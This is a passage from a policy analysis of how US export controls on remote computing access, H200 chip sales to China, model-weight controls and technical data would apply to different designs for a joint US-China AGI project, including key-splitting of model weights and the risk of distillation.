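### Chinese scientists on the project's computers

Suppose the project passes the ownership test, an American company owns its computers, and Chinese scientists train models on them. The remote-access control depends on which organisation the data centre provides computing power "to or for". BIS's account of the control does not mention the nationality of individual users. Three arrangements that look the same to a user could therefore be treated differently.

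If the joint body employs the scientists itself, it is the user when they do its work on its computers. Employing people who are Chinese nationals or live in China does not make it a Chinese company. The argument that no remote-access licence is needed is strongest in this case. Whether controls on technical data cover what the scientists learn on the job is a separate question.

If a Chinese laboratory is a partner with its own account and runs its own experiments on the cluster, the data centre is supplying a Chinese entity. It needs a licence above the threshold, even if the laboratory's staff travel to Canada and work from there.

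An intermediate case is a researcher seconded from a Chinese university or company, who works for the project but still draws a salary from home and will probably go back. Because the control covers indirect access, BIS could argue that the computing power was partly for the home institution, particularly if that institution chose the research topics or received the results. A contract that gives the project sole direction of the work and ownership of its results would weaken this argument. If the treaty promised a Chinese company a copy of the finished model, BIS might similarly argue that the whole cluster was being used for that company.

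It is also unclear how the threshold applies to shared use. If BIS measures the chips set aside for Chinese users, the project could cap their allocation at 700 H200s, which would be useful for experiments but keep them out of the main training run. If BIS measures the size of the cluster they can reach, one account with permission to start a large job might be enough to exceed the threshold. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others, which leaves some doubt about whether each Chinese laboratory would get its own allowance. A project with a dozen Chinese partners should assume that BIS will count them together.

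The rule may not cover computers in the United States. It restricts exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes the target as overseas data centres. A chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data centre in Texas has not been exported. BIS does use the phrase "wherever located" for the data centres, but a licence requirement on exports applies only if there is an export. If the rule does not cover American sites, the 2009 advisory opinion would still govern Chinese use of them. Forethought's plan puts half of the computing power in the United States, so Chinese institutions might need a licence to use only the other half.

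### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may close that remaining gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly rather than through chip exports. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS could regulate foreigners' access, through the internet or cloud services, to any item subject to the EAR.

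The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 as part of a larger package on China and then stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker. It still needs to pass the Senate and be signed by the President. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. Industry groups and some foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such wide powers over a service that crosses borders.

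The Senate and House versions would affect a joint project differently. The Senate text covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents the raw machines. IAPS recommends also covering managed services, in which the provider looks after the machines, because a company could use one to train the same model. The House text appears to also cover finished software that people use online, and could let BIS control access to AI models as well as to chips.

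The Senate version would also leave less room for argument about who counts as Chinese. It covers the Chinese government, entities located or headquartered in China, and any person subject to Chinese jurisdiction. That would clearly include a Chinese ministry that took part directly, and very probably a scientist who logged in from Beijing, whoever the employer was. Hiring Chinese researchers through the joint body would then no longer avoid the question. However, the act would let BIS decide how to use the power it grants, so a licence for the project would remain possible.

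### What each project design would need

The exchange design does not require relaxing this control, since each side trains on its own computers. The November rule does reduce what the Chinese side can contribute to the exchange, because its laboratories can no longer rent large clusters abroad unless the provider gets a licence. China might ask for that access back as a condition of taking part, but the project could do its work without it. Tests that one side wanted to run on the other's machines would often fall below the threshold.

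In the outside-China design, a project licence would be enough, and some versions might not need one. If Chinese institutions were to run large jobs in data centres outside the United States, the project would need a licence naming the institutions, the sites and the purpose. If BIS refused, the project could instead employ the Chinese scientists itself, as long as BIS accepted that their work was not for a Chinese company. Neither route requires BIS to change the general rule for companies such as Megaspeed's customers.

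In this design, the possibility that BIS revokes a licence would be a serious risk for China. If BIS revoked one halfway through a training run, the Chinese members would lose their access, while the other members would keep the computers and everything on them.

The sites-in-China design depends first on whether advanced chips can be located in China. Chinese institutions would also need permission to use the project's foreign data centres remotely, especially if the sites trained a single model together and so counted as linked. The Chinese sites would have to control who logged in to them. For the H200-class chips that BIS will consider case by case, the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A project licence could set stricter terms, such as a fixed list of users and logs that the other members can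 inspect.

The pooled-industry design has the same computing arrangements and would need the same permission. Its engineers might also use chip-design software that runs on a distant server. Under BIS's traditional view, Chinese engineers could use such software online without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it or obtain controlled technology through it. IAPS expects that the Remote Access Security Act could change this treatment too, in which case the project would need a licence for its design tools as well as its computers.

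## Advanced AI chips located in China

A joint project that wants data centres in China as well as abroad would also face the export controls on finished chips located in China (control number 3A090) and the servers that contain them (4A090). BIS has allowed more sales of these chips and servers to China since January 2026 than at any time since 2023, but few had reached Chinese data centres by November.

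### Possessing a chip and using one

A person can use a chip without possessing it, by sending it instructions and receiving the results. The same training run produces the same model whether China possesses the chips or only uses them remotely, but possession also puts the machines in buildings China controls.

The operator of a data centre can see who has logged in and how many chips each job uses and for how long, and it can stop a job. Foreign governments cannot see this information for a server in Shanghai unless its holder agrees to monitoring or inspections. If American officials worry that someone might use the project's chips to design weapons, it will therefore be harder to reassure them about chips in China than about accounts on a cluster in Canada.

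China could also keep the chips after the project ended. If the members fell out after two years, Chinese scientists who had worked remotely would keep what they had learned. If the site were in China, China would also have the servers, probably with some years of useful life left.

Even if a treaty body in Geneva legally owned every server in Shanghai, the Chinese authorities would still control the territory where the servers were located.

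China might understandably want to possess the chips so that nobody abroad could lock its scientists out, foreign operators could not watch their work, and it could run its own programmes on the chips between the project's jobs. These reasons concern security and national advantage. To train a model, the project only needs access to the chips.

### What BIS changed in January 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Five weeks later, BIS eased its licence review policy to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's competing MI325X is just under the TPP limit, and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is far above it.

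The bandwidth limit covers all memory that a chip accesses directly, including memory outside its package, so a designer cannot meet the limit by moving some of the memory elsewhere on the circuit board.

An exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. BIS measures this in aggregate TPP, which for a single product means one chip for China for every two shipped to those American customers. A project that wanted 100,000 H200s in China would need American customers to have received at least 200,000, and every other Chinese buyer would draw on the same allowance. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no allowance because it would have no American sales.

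The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips of similar or greater sophistication for American users. This is hard to promise when chips are scarce. The requirement also suits a joint project badly, because BIS would consider whether American buyers lose out but not whether the United States gains as a member of the project.

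An independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. It checks their TPP, their memory capacity and bandwidth, and the speed of their connections to other chips. It may test a sample from each batch.

**Customers and remote users.** The Chinese buyer must explain how it protects its building and screens its customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are located, or whose parent company is located, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

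Buyers that rent out computing power may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees, or give barred parties remote access to those models. If a Chinese site trained the project's model as a service for the other members, the application would have to name everyone who would receive a copy. Researchers at a Chinese university on the Entity List could not log in to a project site, even one in their own city.

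### The 25 per cent charge

Trump had said that a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China would go to the US government. BIS could not collect this share as a licence fee, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that the government chose an import tariff to avoid this restriction.

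TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, where the testing also takes place. Nvidia must therefore bring the chips into the United States, pay a tariff of 25 per cent of their value, and then export them to China.

According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff applies to imported chips in two narrow performance bands, one around the H200 and the other around the MI325X, and exempts imports for several uses in the United States, including large AI data centres. A project could also ship H200s straight from Taiwan to a site in Canada without paying the tariff, because the chips would never enter the United States. Although the tariff does not mention China, only the project's Chinese sites would be unable to avoid it.

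### What BIS still expects to refuse

BIS reviews licence applications for Blackwell chips, and any others above either limit, with a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to H200-class chips if the exporter omits the required certification or if the chips go to China from a third country. It also applies to chips for a Chinese-owned company's data centre outside China.

Under the EAR, a transfer occurs when an item's user or end use changes within the same foreign country, even if the item does not move. BIS still presumes denial for transfers of H200-class chips within China. If the internet company Tencent gave 10,000 licensed H200s to a joint project, BIS would probably treat this as a transfer and presume denial, although it would review case by case an application to export 10,000 new ones to the project. A government negotiating for the project would want a licence that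 covered chips already in China.

The AI Overwatch Act, introduced in December 2025 by House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast, would add another step. According to Mayer Brown, it would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing any 3A090 or 4A090 item for China. If the bill became law, this requirement would apply to the project's licence.

### Why few H200s reached Chinese data centres

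Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China began slowly. In late February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's August forecast still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

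American licences were not the main constraint on chip shipments to China. On 19 November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

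The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that more than 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. The four companies account for 31 per cent of the approved chips, but the records do not show how many of those chips Nvidia and AMD shipped. The January conditions exclude military users and companies on the Entity List, but do not mention the Pentagon's list.

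Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed these applications. The Commerce Department points to the extra security requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. If that is right, political support for an application can matter more than the standard of review, which would help a project the White House supported.

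Beijing was the larger obstacle. In January, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By August, China was issuing its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report in The Information that Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to run finished models on Chinese processors where they could.

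By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under American export law these chips had already reached China, though no one there could use them. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not say why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

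Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold for the $2.4 billion, but server prices allow a rough estimate. In October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price, about $300,000 a server or $37,000 a chip, is probably closer to what a licensed buyer pays. At that price, Nvidia would have sold about 65,000 chips. The server price also covers other parts, and if the chip alone cost $25,000, Nvidia would have sold 96,000. On either estimate, most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

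A joint project with sites in China would thus need two governments' permission and a willing seller. The Chinese government could presumably remove its own limits for a project it had joined, and the American members could press Nvidia or AMD to supply it. These changes would not involve export controls.

### How many chips a large training run needs

Whether these quantities are large depends on what the project wants to train. Suppose it wants to finish a training run of 10^27 operations, the limit Forethought proposes for national projects, in 90 days on H200s. Assume it uses 16-bit numbers and the chips average 40 per cent of their peak speed. Real clusters fall short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because engineers have to restart jobs when parts fail.

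Ninety days is 90 × 86,400 = 7.78 million seconds. The cluster as a whole must therefore perform

10^27 ÷ 7,780,000 ≈ 1.29 × 10^20 operations a second.

Each H200 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on dense data, so at 40 per cent it contributes

0.4 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 325,000 chips. They would fill about 40,600 eight-chip servers, and the chips alone would draw up to 228 megawatts.

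The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and changing one at a time shows by how much.

| Assumption | H200s needed |
|---|---|
| 10^27 operations, 90 days, 40 per cent of peak, 16-bit numbers | 325,000 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 163,000 |
| 30 per cent of peak instead of 40 | 433,000 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 163,000 |
| 10^26 operations instead of 10^27 | 33,000 |
| 10^28 operations instead of 10^27 | 3,250,000 |

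Engineers can save the most chips by training for longer and using shorter numbers. The H200 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic in training its V3 model in 2024. A project that used them throughout and took 180 days would need about 81,000 chips, although some steps in training usually need longer numbers. The size of the training run affects the number of chips far more than these choices do, and nobody knows how much computation AGI would take.

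At the same 40 per cent, about 143,000 B200s or 245,000 MI325Xs could do the work of 325,000 H200s. BIS allows the H200 but not Blackwell chips such as the B200, so Chinese sites would need more than twice as many chips for the same training as they would with B200s, with more electricity, cabling and failures to manage.

The quantities that the two governments and Nvidia have dealt in look like this beside the basic example:

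| Chips | Number | Compared with 325,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 3.4 million | more than 10 times |
| Commerce Department approved in that period | 879,000 | 2.7 times |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | 1.8 times |
| Beijing might admit, as reported in July | under 200,000 | under two-thirds |
| Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October (estimate) | 65,000 to 96,000 | 20 to 30 per cent |
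| Several large Chinese companies received, each | about 10,000 | 3 per cent |

The chips the US approved over six months would have been enough for the run, but the chips that arrived would not. A company with 10,000 H200s would need eight years to finish it. The approved chips were also split among about ten buyers, and a single run needs most of its chips in a few places with fast links between them.

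A training run of 10^27 operations is large by 2025 standards and probably ordinary for a leading laboratory by late 2026. Developers seldom publish these figures, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs would reach about 4 × 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. Training a model of that size in 90 days would take 1.3 million H200s, more than the Commerce Department approved for all of China.

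Even this calculation gives only the minimum for one model. Researchers also use chips for many smaller experiments before a large training run, and they need more afterwards to test and deploy the model. An AGI project would want several generations of models.

### Which project designs need chips in China

Two of the four designs need no advanced chips in China beyond those China can already get. In the exchange design, the Chinese side trains on the chips it has. More H200s would improve its models and make its results more useful to the other side, but the exchange could go ahead without them. In the outside-China design, the 325,000-chip cluster would be in other countries, and any chips sent to China would only be a reward for joining, as in Forethought's plan.

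The number of chips the sites-in-China design needs in China depends on how the members divide the work. If the Chinese sites did a fifth of the 10^27-operation run, they would need about 65,000 H200s, roughly the low estimate of what Nvidia sold in its best quarter under the new policy. If China and the United States each did half, the Chinese sites would need about 163,000. Either quantity is less than BIS approved for Chinese companies in the first half of the policy's first year, and BIS could license the project under its existing case-by-case review without changing the general rule.

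Blackwell chips would be much harder to get approved, because BIS would have to go against its own presumption of denial. The project might want them because its other sites had them and it is easier to train one model on identical machines. The members could avoid needing them in China by giving the Chinese sites work that does not depend on matching hardware, such as running experiments or testing finished models on H200s.

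The pooled-industry design has the same data centres in China and would also need to import chips for them, at least at first. Its shared factories could supply the chips once they were producing, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

If BIS refused every licence, the Chinese sites would be limited to the chips available inside China. A project that includes the American government could not rely on smuggled chips. Weaker imported chips are easier to get. According to AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. These cards may work well for running models, but a training run that uses several times as many weaker chips spends a larger share of its time on communication between them.

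The remaining substitute is Chinese-made chips. According to Reuters, these do not yet match the H200's capabilities, but a project could make up for slower chips by using more of them, as the comparison between the H200 and the B200 shows. Imported chips are therefore technically required for the sites-in-China design only if Chinese manufacturers cannot produce enough, which depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory they can get.

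## Model weights

If a joint project had data centres in China, they would need a copy of its model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are far easier to move than chips. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each fill one terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. Since November 2026, no entry on the US control list has covered such a file, so governments could share the model without relaxing a control specific to model weights.

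### Four kinds of access

Anyone with a complete, readable copy of the weights can run the model, train it further and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough for the trillion-weight model, while a training run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 325,000 H200s for 90 days. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could run 1,250 copies of a model that would have taken it eight years to train on those chips.

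A member might instead hold an unusable share, a piece of encrypted material that reveals nothing until enough other holders add theirs. The holder cannot run the model but may be able to stop others from running it.

Fine-tuning on someone else's servers lets a user change a model without receiving its weights. The user sends examples of the behaviour they want, the owner's computers train the model on them, and the user then uses the altered version. Since a user could choose examples that weaken the model's safeguards, the owner has to check the examples and test the altered model.

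Sending queries is what a chatbot's customers do. They type a question or have their software send one, and only the answer comes back.

| Access | Can the holder use the model? | Can the holder change it? | Can the owner end the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | Yes, with enough chips | Yes | No |
| Unusable share | Only if enough holders combine theirs | No | Only by encrypting the weights again under a new key and deleting the old files |
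| Fine-tuning on the owner's servers | Yes | Within the owner's limits | Yes |
| Queries | Yes | No | Yes |

### Control number 4E091

The only US control aimed at weights came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Under a new export control classification number, 4E091, exporters needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one whose weights have not been published) anywhere in the world if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of capability. It did not apply the requirement to models trained with less computation because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers had similar models.

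BIS concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture, the design of its calculations, and rivals can reverse engineer much of the rest. Training new weights takes months and thousands of advanced chips. BIS also worried that anyone with the weights could more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping people make weapons.

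Companies headquartered in the United States and 18 partner countries could export model weights under a licence exception, except to China and other D:5 destinations. They had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS presumed denial for everyone else, so it treated recipients in Brazil much like those in China. Its reason was that a single leak could permanently give an adversary the model's full abilities.

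The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, through a foreign direct product rule written for the purpose, so it would still have applied to a project that trained in Canada on Nvidia's chips. Hogan Lovells explains that, inside the United States, cloud companies were to ask certain foreign-owned customers who trained such models whether they planned to export them.

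BIS exempted published weights from the control, along with the weights of closed models no more capable than the best published one. An American company therefore needed permission to send its weights to a Brazilian bank, but not to post them on the internet. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained above the threshold. Because the exemption for closed models depended on the best model published anywhere, a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control by publishing a better one.

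None of these exemptions would have helped a joint project much. A run of 10^27 operations is ten times the threshold, and the project's developers would hope to surpass any model with published weights. If BIS had enforced 4E091, any license application to export the finished weights to China would have faced a presumption of denial.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's chief auditor to examine the legal status of the announcement.

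BIS formally deleted 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, but kept the worldwide scope of its rule on foreign-made AI chips. The BIS press release discusses remote access but does not mention weights.

### What still applies

An item remains subject to the EAR even if its control number is deleted. American goods, software and technology without a control number generally fall into a residual category called EAR99. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence, but they still need one for certain buyers and purposes.

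The Entity List is the most likely obstacle for a joint project. For many of the organisations on it, BIS requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR. If that includes weights, as it probably does, an American laboratory would need a licence to send a model to a listed Chinese university, even though it could send the same model to an unlisted one without a licence.

End-use controls cover such purposes as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, it issued a policy statement on other controls that might apply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. End-use controls are hard to apply to AGI because, while a machine tool has a limited range of uses, a copy in China of a model that can do most intellectual work could help design missiles as well as vaccines. An exporter that knew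 the Chinese government would receive the weights might want a licence, or a written opinion from BIS, even if no rule clearly required a licence.

The licensing terms for H200s also restrict who may receive weights trained on the chips. The project's Chinese sites would probably have to accept these terms.

The foreign direct product rule for weights trained outside the United States covered only items under 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. American export law would cover a model trained in Texas but probably not one trained in Canada. Forethought's plan puts half of the computing power in the United States, so a model's legal position could depend on which data centres trained it.

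Anyone may download published weights, in China or elsewhere. The project could share its model with China by publishing the weights, but this would also give the model to every country that had refused to join. Under Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founders would first have to agree to publication.

The Bureau of Industry and Security assessed in 2025 that developers held their most advanced closed weights closely. If an American company brought an existing model to the project, its own security policy might forbid giving China a copy even if the law allowed it. Forethought's proposal avoids part of this problem because the project would own the models and hire companies to build them. Its draft treaty calls for models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", but such security would be of little use against a member that already had a copy.

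BIS could also bring the control back quickly, since it imposed 4E091 through an interim final rule that took effect before the public could comment. Chinese negotiators who valued access to the weights would therefore have reason to ask for a treaty commitment.

### Splitting the weights among the founders

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding country a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. With nine founders, that means six. Forethought doubts that this is technically feasible, but a footnote names one possible method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

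The usual way to apply the method to a large file is to encrypt the file with a random key and split only the key. A small example with three members, any two of whom can recover the key, shows how the split works. Suppose the key is 7, and all sums use remainders after division by 13. The project picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line

y = 7 + 5x.

Member A receives the value at x = 1, which is 12. Member B receives the value at x = 2, which is 17, or 4 as the remainder after division by 13. Member C receives the value at x = 3, which is 22, or 9 as the remainder. A and B can combine their shares to find the slope (4 − 12 = −8, which is 5 in this arithmetic), then step back to x = 0 to find the key, 12 − 5 = 7. Member A alone learns nothing about the key. For every possible key from 0 to 12, exactly one slope gives 12 at x = 1, so all thirteen keys remain equally likely.

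For a six-of-nine split, the project replaces the line with a curve whose formula includes powers of x up to x^5. Any six points are enough to determine the curve, but with only five, every key is still possible. Real keys are also far too long to guess.

A founder with one share therefore cannot run the model, query it or learn anything about it. Any four founders can keep the weights locked by refusing to help. If three shares were lost, the remaining ones could still decrypt the weights, but if four were lost, nobody could decrypt them again.

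If six founders combine their shares, they recover the key, and anyone with the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights. The members cannot then withdraw their consent. They could encrypt later versions of the model with a new key, but anyone who had kept the old key and file could still read the old version.

The way the key is split also doesn't match Forethought's voting rules. Any two-thirds of the founders could unlock the model, even without two-thirds of the votes, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent. Six of the eight smaller founders could therefore unlock it against American wishes if they had the encrypted file, and they might well have it, since half of the data centres would be in their countries. Washington would probably want a second lock that only it could open.

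A more serious weakness is that chips need readable weights, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for training a large model. During a 90-day run the weights would sit decrypted in the chips' memory and change constantly, and the country hosting the data centre could try to seize them. Some chips can restrict a key to approved software, which would help, but it is hard to be confident that this protection would withstand a government with the hardware in its own laboratory.

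Forethought's main worry here is that the United States might take over the data centres once they had produced AGI, so it adds kill switches that every founder's leaders could use. In the footnotes, the author concedes that the United States might not accept them and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A kill switch could stop a host from running the model on the project's machines, but not from running a copy it had already made.

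China would not receive a share of the key under this plan because it would not be a founder. Making it a tenth holder would add little security risk. The threshold for decryption would rise to seven shares, China's share would reveal nothing by itself, and China could not block decryption alone. If China wanted a veto, the project could split the key so that a Chinese piece was always necessary, but then China could also prevent everyone else from decrypting the model. Either arrangement might reassure China that the others would not use a stored model without its knowledge, but neither would let China use the model.

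### Whether query access is safe

The diffusion rule did not restrict queries to models. BIS reasoned that people around the world could benefit from advanced models through online services while the weights stayed somewhere secure. The same arrangement could let Chinese members of a joint project use the model without giving them a copy. It may not protect the model's abilities, because another model could be trained on its outputs, a process called distillation.

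Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the same skills, though its weights are different and the developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

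On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). CyberInsider reports that the agencies described millions of requests and billions of tokens (fragments of text, often short words) since at least late 2024, aimed at models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory lists the models each company targeted and explains how the company disguised its requests. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China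 is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

China had already rejected a similar White House accusation in April, when its embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The embassy also said Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property very seriously, according to TechRadar.

It is harder to tell how much the companies gained. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, but the quantities suggest that it could have replaced only part of their training. Developers first train large language models on trillions of tokens of text, so billions of tokens could not replace that stage. They could supply much of the later training, in which a model learns from worked examples of reasoning and programming. A company would still need its own chips and a capable model to start from.

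Query access therefore protects the weights well but the abilities they produce rather badly. A joint project would know who its users were, which the American companies often did not, but it would have more trouble recognising distillation because legitimate use would also be heavy. If 1,000 researchers each used a million tokens a day, their legitimate work would use a billion tokens a day. They would probably also need to see the model's full reasoning, which commercial providers often withhold and which is especially useful for training another model.

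Distillation could also weaken a treaty limit on training, such as the 10^27 operations that Forethought would allow national projects. A country that used the project's answers as training data could get a better model out of the same number of operations, and inspectors who only counted operations would miss it. The new model might also lack the original's safeguards. The members could ban training on the project's outputs, but they would need to inspect one another's training data to enforce the ban. Forethought also proposes restricted query access for non-members in good standing, so China could distil the model even if it stayed out.

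Under BIS's long-standing view of remote software, ordinary queries need no export licence. But if answering one Chinese laboratory's queries kept more than about 760 H200s busy in a data centre outside the United States, BIS might regard this as supplying computing power under its November rule.

### Sharing weights in the four designs

In the exchange design, neither side needs the other's weights. The two sides could let each other query their models for safety tests, or swap models that are already public. If the members also agreed to exchange closed weights, the American side would only have to check the recipients and their purposes. The laboratories' reluctance would probably be a bigger obstacle than the law.

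In the outside-China design, Chinese members need to use and alter the model, which they can do on the project's servers. Researchers who study the model's inner workings need to see its intermediate calculations as well as its answers, but software on the servers can show them these without letting them download the weights. The project could therefore keep every copy of the weights outside China, and the main risks would be theft and distillation.

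If the project had sites in China, readable weights would be there whenever those sites trained or ran the main model. When training is spread across distant sites, each site usually holds a full copy of the model, and the sites regularly combine their changes. Engineers could split the model across countries so that no site had all of it, but the parts would have to exchange data constantly over long distances, which would slow training severely. The members could instead limit the Chinese sites to smaller models and separate experiments. If they included the Chinese sites in the main training run, they would have to accept that China could keep the trained model.

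The pooled-industry design involves the same choice for its data centres. The shared factories do not affect that choice, because making chips does not require the weights of the model that will run on them.

In all four designs, the American government could permit what the project needed without restoring or relaxing 4E091. A project licence would matter only if a listed organisation or a restricted use were involved. The members would still have to decide how far to trust China with the model, because they could not take it back after sharing it.

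## Technical data and know-how

Even if the Chinese members of a joint project never held a chip or a copy of the model, they would learn from the work, and nobody could take that knowledge back. US export law tightly restricts knowledge of how to make advanced chips but barely restricts knowledge of how to train models. The rules China drafted in October 2026 are stricter on training methods than the American ones.

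### What counts as technology

The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. Source code counts as software, a separate category subject to many of the same rules.

A general note in the control list limits the main control numbers for know-how, 3E001 for chips and chipmaking machines and 4E001 for computers, to "required" information, meaning the part that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. For an H200, the layout that fits enough multiplier circuits on one die to reach a TPP of 15,800 is required in this sense, but a lecture on multiplier circuits is not, since it applies equally to a pocket calculator.

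The EAR does not apply to published information or to the results of fundamental research. Information counts as published if anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, such as a journal article or a talk at an open conference. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish its results and have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national security reasons. The results are exempt even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish them.

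The research exclusion covers a study's results but not the controlled information used to produce them. If an equipment maker shares its confidential etching recipe with a university, the university may publish its findings, but the recipe stays controlled under 3E001. A project that kept its best training methods secret, as an AGI project surely would, could not use the exclusion for them. Those methods would not necessarily need a licence, though, because information subject to the EAR needs one only if its control number, recipient or end use triggers the requirement.

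### Foreign nationals and US persons

Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The EAR call this a deemed export. A drawing on a screen or a factory tour can be enough.

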